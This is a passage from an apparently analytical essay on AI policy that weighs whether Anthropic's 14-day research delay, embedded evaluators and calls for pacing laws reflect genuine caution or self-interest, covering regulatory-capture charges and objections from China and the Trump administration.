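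Anthropic benefits from some of these measures too. Better security protects its most valuable property from theft. Better filters make it less likely that the government will force it to withdraw a model again, as happened in June. VandeHei and Allen cite reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. The delay may persuade a few of them to stay. Amodei also announced the delay after Anthropic had sold its shares, when the news could no longer affect the price it received.

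Even so, a company that cared only about protecting its lead wouldn't choose to start six weeks late when a rival was level with it. A company that only wanted publicity could have published the essay and kept to its schedule.

### Fourteen days instead of sixty

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, although Amodei wants a law to require at least 60. How far the wait sets a developer back depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did, a 14-day wait sets the developer back by a little over two days, a 60-day wait by 10 days, and a 90-day wait by 15.

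Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a quarter of what it asks the law to require, which is roughly what a developer trapped in a race should do. It can absorb a delay of two days for each model, but a delay of ten could matter more if rivals didn't wait. A developer that wanted credit for restraint while giving up as little as possible would also choose 14 days. Anthropic could show which motive it has by promising to wait 60 days once its main rivals verifiably did the same. The promise would require nothing more of Anthropic until they agreed, and would then burden all of them about equally.

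Embedded evaluators are meant to make that kind of promise possible. OpenAI paused in September without knowing whether its rivals would hold themselves to the same standard. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious developers need shared rules so that less cautious ones don't leave them behind. Evaluators inside each company could at least tell the others who was keeping to the rules. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which exposes it to embarrassment and possible leaks, but they can't reassure it about companies that won't let them in.

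Karpf doubts that the arrangement will work even at Anthropic. Bank supervisors have desks inside banks because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no such backing. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's funders pay them as much as its employees earn, they will have the same financial interests as the people they are checking. He compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's October assessment supports his concern, although a company can have legitimate secrets to protect.

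### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argues that big developers can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while small companies that make many custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, at the third quarter's rate, and 20% of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million.

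Amodei wants to exempt smaller companies that are unlikely to build frontier models. Lawfare notes that he points to laws in California and New York, which have provisions that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue. Start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden, possibly because large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

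Exempting small companies also weakens the law. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and modify, leaving few safeguards. Covering those models would burden the companies Sacks wants to protect, but exempting them would leave some of the danger unregulated. An exemption based on what a model can do, rather than on its maker's revenue, would be more precise, but someone would first have to test the model.

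Sacks's argument applies better to the cost of audits than to limits on speed. A start-up with no frontier model loses nothing if frontier developers have to wait 60 days before using their models for research. The waiting period might even help the start-up catch up, but it would hurt a newcomer that had reached the frontier and wanted to move faster than the established companies, as Anthropic and xAI did a few years ago.

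Karpf thinks Amodei shouldn't be the one to set the pace, however sincere he is. He objects that Amodei wants governments to require practices that Anthropic already follows, and expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He would prefer regulators to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold developers liable for harm. The proposals in Amodei's November essay partly meet this objection, since they would keep liability and let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. According to Stanton, Amodei also warned in the essay that the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself. Amodei still chooses which principles to put before Congress, however.

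Mowshowitz doesn't think the race to the top justifies the speed it adds to AI development, because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but writes that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

### The view from China

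The Chinese government has more reason than American start-ups to suspect that Amodei is protecting a lead. In September he warned that everyone would be in serious danger if China took the lead, and wrote that pacing could preserve America's advantage. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said fearmongering and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

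If both countries slowed down equally while the chip restrictions stayed in place, China would remain behind and might fall further back. A Chinese official could therefore believe that Amodei is sincerely afraid of AI and still reject his terms. Amodei replies that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be dangerous in itself. He is open about wanting to protect the US lead, so the Chinese objection is mainly to his view of China and only partly to his honesty.

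Trump has the opposite objection, that slowing down would give China a chance to catch up. He said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that he had been inclined to think the developers' calls were "purely performative". When he saw how little either government wanted to slow down, he decided that it almost didn't matter whether they were.

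### How to tell concern from self-interest

Developers can support the same limits for selfish or unselfish reasons. In the two-developer game, even developers that care nothing about disaster gain more if both go slow, so they would support a law that slowed them both. A developer that cared about everybody's safety would support the same law. A developer's call for such a law therefore shows that it thinks it would be better off without the race, but not whether it is acting for its own benefit or for everybody's.

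A developer reveals more about its motives when it supports a rule that would leave it worse off than racing would. For example, OpenAI could propose a ceiling that its own next model would reach before anyone else's. Anthropic could support a ceiling that let rivals catch up with it, or publish safety methods that would win it customers if kept private. Support that lasts through changes in the lead is also evidence of motive, because a developer that wants to protect its position should lose interest in speed limits when it falls behind, and one that wants time to catch up should lose interest when it pulls ahead.

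Anthropic will face such a test in January, when it must decide whether to begin training its next model. Amodei has said it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic still waited after a rival released a much better model, the delay would be hard to explain as anything but caution. Declaring itself satisfied within days of such a release would suggest that the delay had depended on competition all along. Outsiders could judge more easily if Anthropic published the results it needed to see before any such release took place.

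The companies' private lobbying of the new Congress will test their public support for shared limits. In the United States, companies must disclose which bills they tried to influence and roughly how much they spent, but not which side they took. Lawmakers and their staff could reveal more by publishing the amendments that each company proposed. If Anthropic asked for exceptions to liability, or OpenAI asked for a federal law that overrode state laws, that company would be trying to avoid harsher rules, whatever its leaders had written in November.
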